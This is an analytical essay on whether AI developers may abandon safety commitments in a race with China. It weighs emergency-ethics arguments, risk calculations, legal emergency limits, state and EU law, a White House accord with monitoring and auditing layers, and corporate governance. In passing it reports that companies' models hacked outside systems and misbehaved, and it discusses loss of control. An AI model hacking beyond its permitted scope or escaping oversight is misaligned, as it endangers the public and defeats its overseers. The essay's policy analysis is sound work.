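The usual argument for a decisive advantage is that AI able to do nearly all work would enormously speed up science and the economy, and its owner would soon have far better weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. It also cites other writers who think spies would soon erase any advantage.

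Bauschard asks what the leading country would be ahead in. One country might have the best model while another has more robots, factories and engineers, and a model's high test scores don't mean that a country can manufacture drones. He would worry about a specific ability, such as cyberattacks that the other side could neither detect nor recover from, if it worked outside the laboratory and lasted beyond the next model release.

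These objections don't show that a lead would be harmless. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them. The danger could be grave enough, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence Britain had in 1940, when the Nazis had shown in Poland what their victory would mean.

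*Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys* (2009) casts doubt on whether Walzer's argument applies to threats that no enemy intends, such as pandemics and earthquakes. China losing control of its AI would be a threat of this kind. A developer relying on Walzer therefore has a stronger case when it fears conquest than when it fears a rival's accident.

### How close is the danger?

Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. On 3 December 2026 the best model with downloadable weights was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score an American model had reached 93 days earlier, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grew each day without a better open model. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026, using an index that combines many tests.

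The gap seems wider in hacking, which matters more to an army than most exam-style tests do. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that China's GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, put the lag of the earlier GLM-5.2 at four to seven months, down from six to ten for previous open models. Its American counterpart, CAISI, still judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the overall difference in performance at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record, though we can't tell from a percentage how long the difference would take to make up.

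Most of these figures compare models that anyone can download with models that companies keep on their own computers, so they only roughly measure the gap between the two countries. Developers in either country may also have stronger models they haven't released.

The lag is short enough for a long American pause to matter. According to Bauschard, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If every American developer paused for six weeks and China did not, the pause would use up nearly half of the 93 days. But catching up with the American developers would not necessarily let China dominate the world, because as far as outsiders know, none of them has AI that could give its owner that power. The best reason to think the danger is close is that AI may soon improve itself very quickly, which could make a lead of a few months decisive with little warning.

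A pause by one American company is much less likely to put China in front, because another American company would probably take the lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that the actual race is mostly among companies based in the United States. The danger from China would hardly justify Anthropic in hurrying to stay ahead of Google.

Past delays don't suggest that a few weeks decide everything either. According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months, longer than China's whole lag on Raschka's measure. Even so, Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model in Raschka's comparison in early December. Its research continued during the delay, though, so it gave up less than four months of progress.

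### Is China racing?

The belief in an existential race also depends on what China is trying to do. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, says the story that China is racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote him and agree that China does not obviously talk or behave in public as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. They also don't see the level of secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race.

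They doubt that even the American government has consistently raced. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, and allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that thought a rival was about to gain decisive power would be unlikely to let that rival buy the chips to do it.

Many of those who describe AI as a race benefit from doing so. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that the idea justifies huge investments and helps companies shape the rules that govern them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes senators of both parties on the need to beat China, and Sam Altman asking for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". These benefits are a reason to check the claim carefully, but they don't show that it is false.

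Others think almost any slowdown would help China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, points out that people downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months, and fears that much of the developing world will come to depend on Chinese AI. He thinks Amodei's proposed inspections and release tests would stop American companies from offering free models to compete. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct". Leavy's figures are good evidence of China's growing influence, but a popular model doesn't give a country the power to conquer others.

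Chinese companies are trying to catch up. In February Anthropic accused three of them of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Decoder. This technique, called distillation, trains one model on another's answers. It is evidence of determined competition, but we can't infer from it whether the Chinese government is seeking a decisive advantage. Copying is also unlikely to produce one, since it mostly helps a company catch up.

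Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism therefore seems right about the most extreme claims, though it doesn't show that America could stop without risk. China's aims may also change. Rendall and colleagues warn that China could feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting a race is under way, so a developer that cites the race to justify dropping safeguards could help start one.

### What else could keep a rival from winning?

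Even if China were racing, a developer would have to show that nothing less dangerous than dropping safeguards could stop it. Restricting China's access to chips could gain much more time than the safeguards would take. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate on Anthropic's behalf, called advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

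America starts with a large advantage. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one or two years. In a scenario described by The Decoder, Anthropic thinks America could lead by 12 to 24 months if it closed the loopholes in its export controls and stopped distillation. Even 12 months is more than eight times as long as the six weeks in the imagined emergency.

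Those estimates are rough, and Anthropic has an interest in the policy it recommends. Smuggling also weakens the controls. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. Export controls also work slowly, so they wouldn't stop a rival only a month from success. But governments know about this option now, so if they neglect it until the last month, they will be partly to blame for having no alternative, much as Britain was after building an air force suited mainly to bombing cities. A developer has a better excuse, since it doesn't control export policy.

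Better security would protect a developer's lead more directly than dropping safeguards would, and it is one of the main things developers promise in their safety policies. If a developer finishes six weeks sooner but leaves its model's weights easy to steal, the hostile state may have the same model within days. The developer would therefore need to identify which safeguard was causing the decisive delay and drop only that one. It might have a case for shortening a test of how politely the model refuses requests, but it would have a very poor one for neglecting security.

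Agreement with China is harder but no longer far-fetched. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomes the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Before the two governments met in September, the Center for American Progress urged them to discuss loss of control over AI and ways to moderate the speed of its development. Greminger thinks a shared fear of disaster could be enough to begin cooperating, even without much trust. Each side would still need to know that the other was complying. American developers have a similar problem among themselves, and Fortune (2026) reports that they want government-backed rules that could make a slowdown verifiable and bind all of them at once.

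Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing safety research, which doesn't depend on checking what the other side is doing. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. No state benefits when a rival loses control of its most dangerous weapons, and the same should be true of AI. Developers would have to choose carefully what to share, because some safety research also makes models more capable.

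### Would dropping safeguards lower the risk?

A developer might drop its safeguards, win the race and still leave the world in more danger. The following example uses invented numbers to show how. A "disaster" here means that people lose control of AI or a hostile state uses it to impose a lasting tyranny.

With safeguards, the developer has a 0.4 chance of winning. If it wins, its AI has a 0.05 chance of causing a disaster. Otherwise the rival wins, and the chance of disaster is 0.3. The total risk of disaster is (0.4 × 0.05) + (0.6 × 0.3), or 0.20. Dropping the safeguards raises the developer's chance of winning to 0.6, but it also raises the chance that its own AI causes a disaster.

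| What happens | Developer's chance of winning | Risk if the developer wins | Risk if the rival wins | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps its safeguards | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| Developer drops them, and its AI becomes much more dangerous | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Developer drops them, and its AI becomes somewhat more dangerous | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| As in the row above, but the rival responds in kind | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.28 |

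If the rival doesn't respond, dropping the safeguards lowers the total risk only if the developer's own risk stays below about 0.13. The developer would find it hard to tell whether its risk was 0.1 or 0.2, because it would have skipped the safety work needed to measure it.

The result also depends on how dangerous the rival is. If the developer's own risk rises to 0.1, dropping safeguards helps only if the rival's risk is above 0.2. There is some reason to expect a Chinese winner to be less careful. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a safety lag among open models, the best of which are Chinese. But a developer that wants to go faster is likely to overestimate the rival's risk.

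In the last row, the rival responds by cutting its own safeguards. The chances of winning return to what they were, but both sides' AI is now more dangerous, so the total risk of disaster rises considerably, to 0.28. A rival might not notice in time to respond, but players in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han tended to copy each other's risk-taking.

Adding the two kinds of disaster together also hides a trade between them. Suppose half of the rival's 0.3 is the risk of losing control and half is the risk of tyranny, while the developer's AI poses only a risk of losing control. In the most favourable case for dropping safeguards, where the total falls from 0.20 to 0.18, the risk of tyranny falls from 0.09 to 0.06, but the risk of losing control rises from 0.11 to 0.12. That trade is worth making only if tyranny is at least a third as bad as losing control. Compton, who preferred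 Nazi slavery to a small chance of ending humanity, would probably have refused it.

Helping the rival become safer can reduce total risk more than beating it. If shared research lowered the rival's risk from 0.3 to 0.25 and the developer kept its safeguards, the total would fall to 0.17, lower than in any row of the table.

The developer would also need to say when the safeguards would return. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who in 2024 called for America to race, thought a healthy lead would let it "cash in" some of its advantage to make AI safe. Under that plan, the emergency would at least have an end. But a developer in a close race may never feel far enough ahead to slow down, and if its model escapes or somebody steals it, restoring the safeguards won't bring it back.

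### How an AI race differs from a war

A developer that drops its safeguards may cause the disaster it is trying to prevent, or a worse one, whereas bombing Hamburg could not have given Hitler control of Britain. Walzer's leaders accept the certainty of committing a crime to prevent a possible catastrophe, but the developer would be risking one catastrophe to prevent another. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who find losing unacceptable might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control".

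The two cases also endanger different people. British bombs killed people in enemy territory, while an uncontrollable AI would threaten everyone, including the developer's own employees and their families. Taking a risk is somewhat fairer when you share it, but people in Brazil and Nigeria would share this one too, and they haven't chosen the developer, can't dismiss its leaders and may not care much which of two foreign powers wins. Walzer allows leaders to act for a community because their office is to protect it, and nobody has given a company's chief executive such an office for humanity.

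A company isn't a political community, so it could invoke a supreme emergency only on behalf of a people in danger. Dropping safeguards might save the country, but it would also bring the company customers and raise its share price. Its leaders may be sincere, but they would have their own fortunes at stake while judging a danger that only they and a few competitors could measure.

Every rival could make the same claim at once. In a war, usually only the losing side can say that it faces destruction, but in a close race each developer can say that it is about to lose and believe that its own AI would be the safest. Chinese developers could say it too. Bauschard points out that an overwhelming American lead might make China think its time to act was running out, and he cites a warning that Chinese leaders might attack American interests or move against Taiwan before it did. If a principle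 permits every competitor to drop its safeguards, the likely result is the one in the last row of the table.

### Could a government authorise it?

A defender of the argument can reply that the company should seek government authorisation instead of deciding alone. A government represents a political community and has a recognised duty to protect it. It could check the company's fears against secret intelligence, tighten export controls, and order American developers to pool their work instead of racing one another. It could also take the profits so that nobody got rich from the emergency. Voters, and perhaps courts, could hold it responsible afterwards. Authorisation would therefore mean that a legitimate authority made the decision, and it would reduce the conflict of interest if the government used these powers.

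Authorisation from the US government would not make the model any safer or give people in other countries a say. The Chinese government could authorise its own developers in the same way, and it might be more likely to respond in kind to an order from Washington than to a decision by one company. Officials would also depend heavily on what the developers told them about their models.

A government can be as eager to race as a company, as Hegseth's memo on military AI suggests. Britain's bombing of German cities was properly authorized throughout, yet it continued for years after the emergency had passed. A president who wanted to waive a developer's safeguards would have to show, among other things, that no less dangerous option remained. That would be hard while the same government was letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

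## What makes a promise harder to discard in an emergency?

A developer that decides for itself whether it faces an emergency is in much the same position as a government that wants to suspend its citizens' rights. Lawyers have spent decades trying to restrain such governments, and AI companies could borrow some of their methods.

### Who decides that there is an emergency?

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty in force since 1976, allows a government to suspend some rights during an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The government must officially declare the emergency and suspend rights only as far as the situation strictly requires. It must immediately tell the other member states, through the UN Secretary-General, which rights it has suspended and why, and must also tell them when the suspension ends. It may never suspend certain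 rights, including freedom of thought and freedom from torture and slavery.

These conditions overlap with the five-part test for a supreme emergency, but outsiders can check whether they are met. In 1981 the UN Human Rights Committee, the panel of experts that monitors the treaty, ruled on a complaint from Uruguayans whom the military government had banned from politics for fifteen years. The committee refused to accept Uruguay's claim of an emergency as a justification because the government gave no details. The committee could not enforce its decision, and the military stayed in power until 1985.

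National courts can reject emergency measures even when they accept that there is an emergency. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain declared an emergency so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. In 2004 its highest court ruled against the detentions. Nearly all the judges accepted that there was an emergency, but most found that the detentions could not be strictly necessary, because British suspects who posed a similar threat remained free. Parliament replaced the scheme the next year. Because the judges could see that the government was acting inconsistently, they did not have to settle how grave the danger was, which depended on secret intelligence. An outside reviewer could check an AI developer's consistency too. The reviewer might struggle to judge how close China was to overtaking America, but could easily ask why a company that said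 it had no time for safety tests was still launching products such as a shopping assistant.

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to prevent emergencies that never end. A president could act alone for only a week or two. A majority of the legislature would then have to approve the emergency, and its approval would lapse after two or three months. Extending the emergency for another two months would take 60% of the votes, the next two months 70%, and every later extension 80%. A small minority could therefore end the emergency unless the danger was obvious to almost everyone. Under American law, by contrast, the president can renew a national emergency every year, and Congress can usually end one only with the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Presidents have kept renewing the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over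 Iran in 1979.

South Africa's constitution contains a milder version of Ackerman's idea. After the first extension, 60% of the National Assembly must vote to prolong a state of emergency. When Covid arrived in 2020, the government avoided this rule by declaring a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute. A minister could extend that month by month, and it lasted two years. An AI company with a demanding emergency procedure would be similarly tempted to avoid it by deciding that its model had not quite reached the threshold, so there was no emergency to declare.

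Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer settles questions of interpretation. The officer and the chief executive make the first judgement on whether a risk assessment is good enough for the company to go ahead. Even when the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve, approval doesn't get harder each time, so the same people can accept the same argument in every risk report. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months.

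Outside reviewers have a smaller role, and can criticise a decision but not block it. If the public version of a report on a highly capable model leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk, at least one outside reviewer must see each section in full. The reviewers can't have a financial stake in Anthropic, and they publish their own assessment. Anthropic asks for that assessment within 30 days but doesn't promise to wait for it.

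Ackerman's schedule would need changes before it suited an AI company. The company would have to get approval before it dropped a safeguard, not two weeks later, because it can't recall a model that has escaped or been stolen. A government, by contrast, can free its detainees when the legislature refuses to extend an emergency. The people voting would also have to include some who are inclined to refuse. Ackerman could count on an opposition party, but a board of eight people who all think the race is existential may vote unanimously to drop the safeguard every time.

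Developers may find it easier to copy the list of rights that governments can never suspend. Telling the truth about a model's risks and recording each decision to drop a safeguard put a developer at very little disadvantage in a race. Strong security for model weights even protects the developer's lead. A company could make these promises absolute, since it would struggle to explain why any emergency required it to break them.

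### What does the law require?

California, New York and the European Union have made some safety commitments legally binding. California's SB 53 applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and most of the large developers have signed at least part of a code of practice for meeting them.

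| Law | If a developer changes its safety policy | If it breaks the policy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | It must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days | Fine of up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
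| EU AI Act and code of practice | Signatories must send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days | No separate offence, but breaching the Act can cost 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

SB 53 prohibits a large developer from breaking its own policy but allows it to change that policy. A company could drop a limit, start training the next day and publish its reasons a month later. Anthropic promises slightly more, since it will publish any new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy by the day it takes effect. But Anthropic deals with its legal duties in separate documents, so California may not be able to enforce a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic would still break the law if it made a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages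 catastrophic risks.

The American fines are too small to influence anyone who thinks that losing the race means disaster. Basu reported that Anthropic's prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and a $1 million fine is less than one two-millionth of that. European fines are much larger. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion, though a company might accept even that if it expected to lose the race otherwise.

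Laws can restrain companies in ways other than fines. An engineer who would go along with a change of company policy may refuse to break a statute, and SB 53 protects employees who assess the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. A law also binds competitors, so a careful company gives up less by obeying it than by keeping a promise that nobody else has made.

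The European rules come closest to an order to stop. Companies that signed the code's safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and the European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. New York's legislature passed a comparable limit in 2025 that would have forbidden releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated its removal. The European rules don't cover AI intended only for military or national security purposes, where the fear of losing a race is likely to be strongest. They would also be harder to apply to a developer that kept a model for its own research than to one that sold it in Europe.

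The state laws may not last. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws, though it had not been enacted as of July, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

Amodei wants Congress to go further than the states have. In his November essay, he proposes a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, he adds that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas. He also thinks a company should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness, even if it obeyed the new law. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

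The speed limit would matter most in an emergency, because a company couldn't lift it by rewriting its own policy, but it would also come under the most pressure. The longest wait Amodei has suggested, 90 days, is about as long as the gap between the best American models and the best Chinese open model in early December. If Chinese developers seemed to be catching up, lawmakers would face urgent demands to suspend the limit. They could resist more easily if the law already stated who could suspend it, for how long and on what evidence.

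### Can rivals hold one another to a promise?

Until such a law exists, developers have to rely on each other's word. Six of them made the same promises in the White House accord of September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

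The accord contained no dates. In December the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January, and they aim to convene the board committee by the same date. These pledges are voluntary too, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

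A company gives up little by hiring an auditor, so meeting the December deadline will be weak evidence of what it would do after a bad audit. The accord makes the board committee responsible for getting problems fixed, but none of its four layers requires the company to stop training in the meantime. If the directors already believe that delay means disaster, an audit will help them understand the danger of continuing but won't make them any less afraid of delay.

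Embedded evaluators could learn more than an auditor who visits once a year. Amodei's plan, as described in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), would give them offices, access badges and company laptops. They could watch training as it happened and notice if a company quietly dropped a safeguard. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers that AI evaluators lack, but a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York still found that its examiners deferred too much to the banks.

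Rivals must also trust the evaluators. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that many safety research organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and accept free use of the companies' models. Sceptics raised a similar concern about METR, which Anthropic had suggested as an evaluator, saying that its ties to Anthropic would make it unacceptable to competitors. This problem is especially serious for conditional commitments, since Google has little reason to slow down if it distrusts the evaluator that vouched for Anthropic.

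Developers also need to agree on what they are limiting. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity as the shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so a lower number means a better model. Companies would find it harder to dispute whether a model had reached a numerical limit than whether it was "highly capable". But perplexity mostly reflects the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without lowering its perplexity, so a company could keep racing while staying within the limit.

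OpenAI has also made a statement that doesn't depend on its rivals. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the post that set out OpenAI's two principles for the industry, Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them saying that every frontier developer should be willing to make this commitment. The commitment resembles Compton's condition for building the atomic bomb, but it can constrain OpenAI only if somebody can say in advance what losing control would look like. The shared standards OpenAI proposes are partly an attempt to define this.

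### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products could easily count as one. Good intentions are not much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court said they should take that argument to Congress.

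Judges are suspicious because rivals who meet to discuss safety can also agree to neglect it. In an earlier case, from 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting guilt.

Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wants an American antitrust waiver, but Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that companies have nobody to ask for one in Europe. The European Commission stopped approving individual agreements in advance in 2004, so companies must judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal and risk a fine if they are wrong.

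Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News. He is right about most of what the companies have proposed, since each can delay its own training, admit evaluators and publish its risks without anyone's permission. The law mainly hinders a binding promise that each will slow down if the others do, which is also the promise a company with several close rivals most needs. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Olson reports that David Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have similarly warned that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could lock in their lead.

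American law already contains a narrower exemption that might meet some of these objections. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose, which is a version of Article 4's strict necessity. The government used this procedure in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. To use it for AI, the administration would have to regard slowing down as a matter of national defence, but so far it has mostly talked about speed in those terms.

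### Boards, trustees and staff

The clearest test of an AI company's board came in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees, many of whom were about to sell shares at a high price, threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board had not said it was stopping a dangerous model, so this wasn't a test of a safety commitment. But it showed that a board's legal power gives it little control if the staff and investors side with the chief executive.

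OpenAI's present safeguard has more outside support. When the company reorganised in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that a safety committee of its board could halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own policy allowed it. Officials would have to be willing to enforce these commitments during a race, but Altman can't remove the committee's power by rewriting OpenAI's policy.

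Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect most of the board. That should make the directors less sensitive to the share price. It does less to correct a mistaken belief about the race, since a trustee with no money at stake can still share Amodei's fear of authoritarian AI. The trust also works slowly, so a reckless training run might be over before it could replace the directors who approved it. The trust already existed when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026.

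Employees can react faster. Anthropic lets them report breaches of its policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and gives the board a summary of the reports every quarter. It has also promised not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. By contrast, until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

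Managers may ignore warnings even when employees have good channels for raising them. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Employees whose warnings have no effect can still resign. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. In early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

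Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for slower development soon after Coxon's resignation. ABC News links the two, but the companies' models had also misbehaved that summer, so nobody can say how much the resignation contributed. It had more effect than Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos, which he was forbidden to explain to his colleagues. But a person can resign only once, and each careful employee who leaves makes the remaining staff slightly more willing to race. Resignations probably put the most pressure on a company while it still needs scarce researchers, and that need may shrink as AI does more of the research.

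### What if the government wants to race?

Several of these devices depend on public officials, who may be as afraid of losing as the companies are. In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an order on reviewing new AI models because he disliked the text. He told reporters that America was leading China and he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). The order he signed in early June made the reviews voluntary. In September, at the signing of an industry accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Basu summarised the accord as a deal for companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

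In June, however, the same administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. A government that badly wants to win can evidently still stop a release within days, which is faster than any auditor, trust or foreign regulator has moved.

But the order is weak evidence that the government would enforce a slowdown. Export controls are meant to keep technology away from foreign rivals, so withdrawing a model that rivals might misuse is consistent with believing in a race. Anthropic lost sales, but it did not have to stop training. The government was also using powers written for another purpose, against a company that disputed how serious the problem was. Four months earlier, the Defense Department had pushed the other way, demanding that Anthropic lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

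A promise is therefore safer if no single official can release the company from it. Ackerman's remedy for a frightened president was to give a veto to people the president doesn't control. Some authorities already have this independence. California can enforce its own statute unless Congress overrides it, and the European Commission doesn't answer to Washington. Their officials may be frightened too, but they are less likely to fear the same thing at the same time. Californian officials could fear an accident more than a Chinese lead, and European officials may not care much which American company is ahead.

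Congress may become another check. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. They could hold hearings on whether the companies have kept the accord's deadlines, or pass a bill like Amodei's speed limit. Trump would have to sign it unless two-thirds of each house voted to override his veto. Mascellino reports that the accord he signed allows that its measures might eventually become law, but Trump has also said that AI companies should police themselves.
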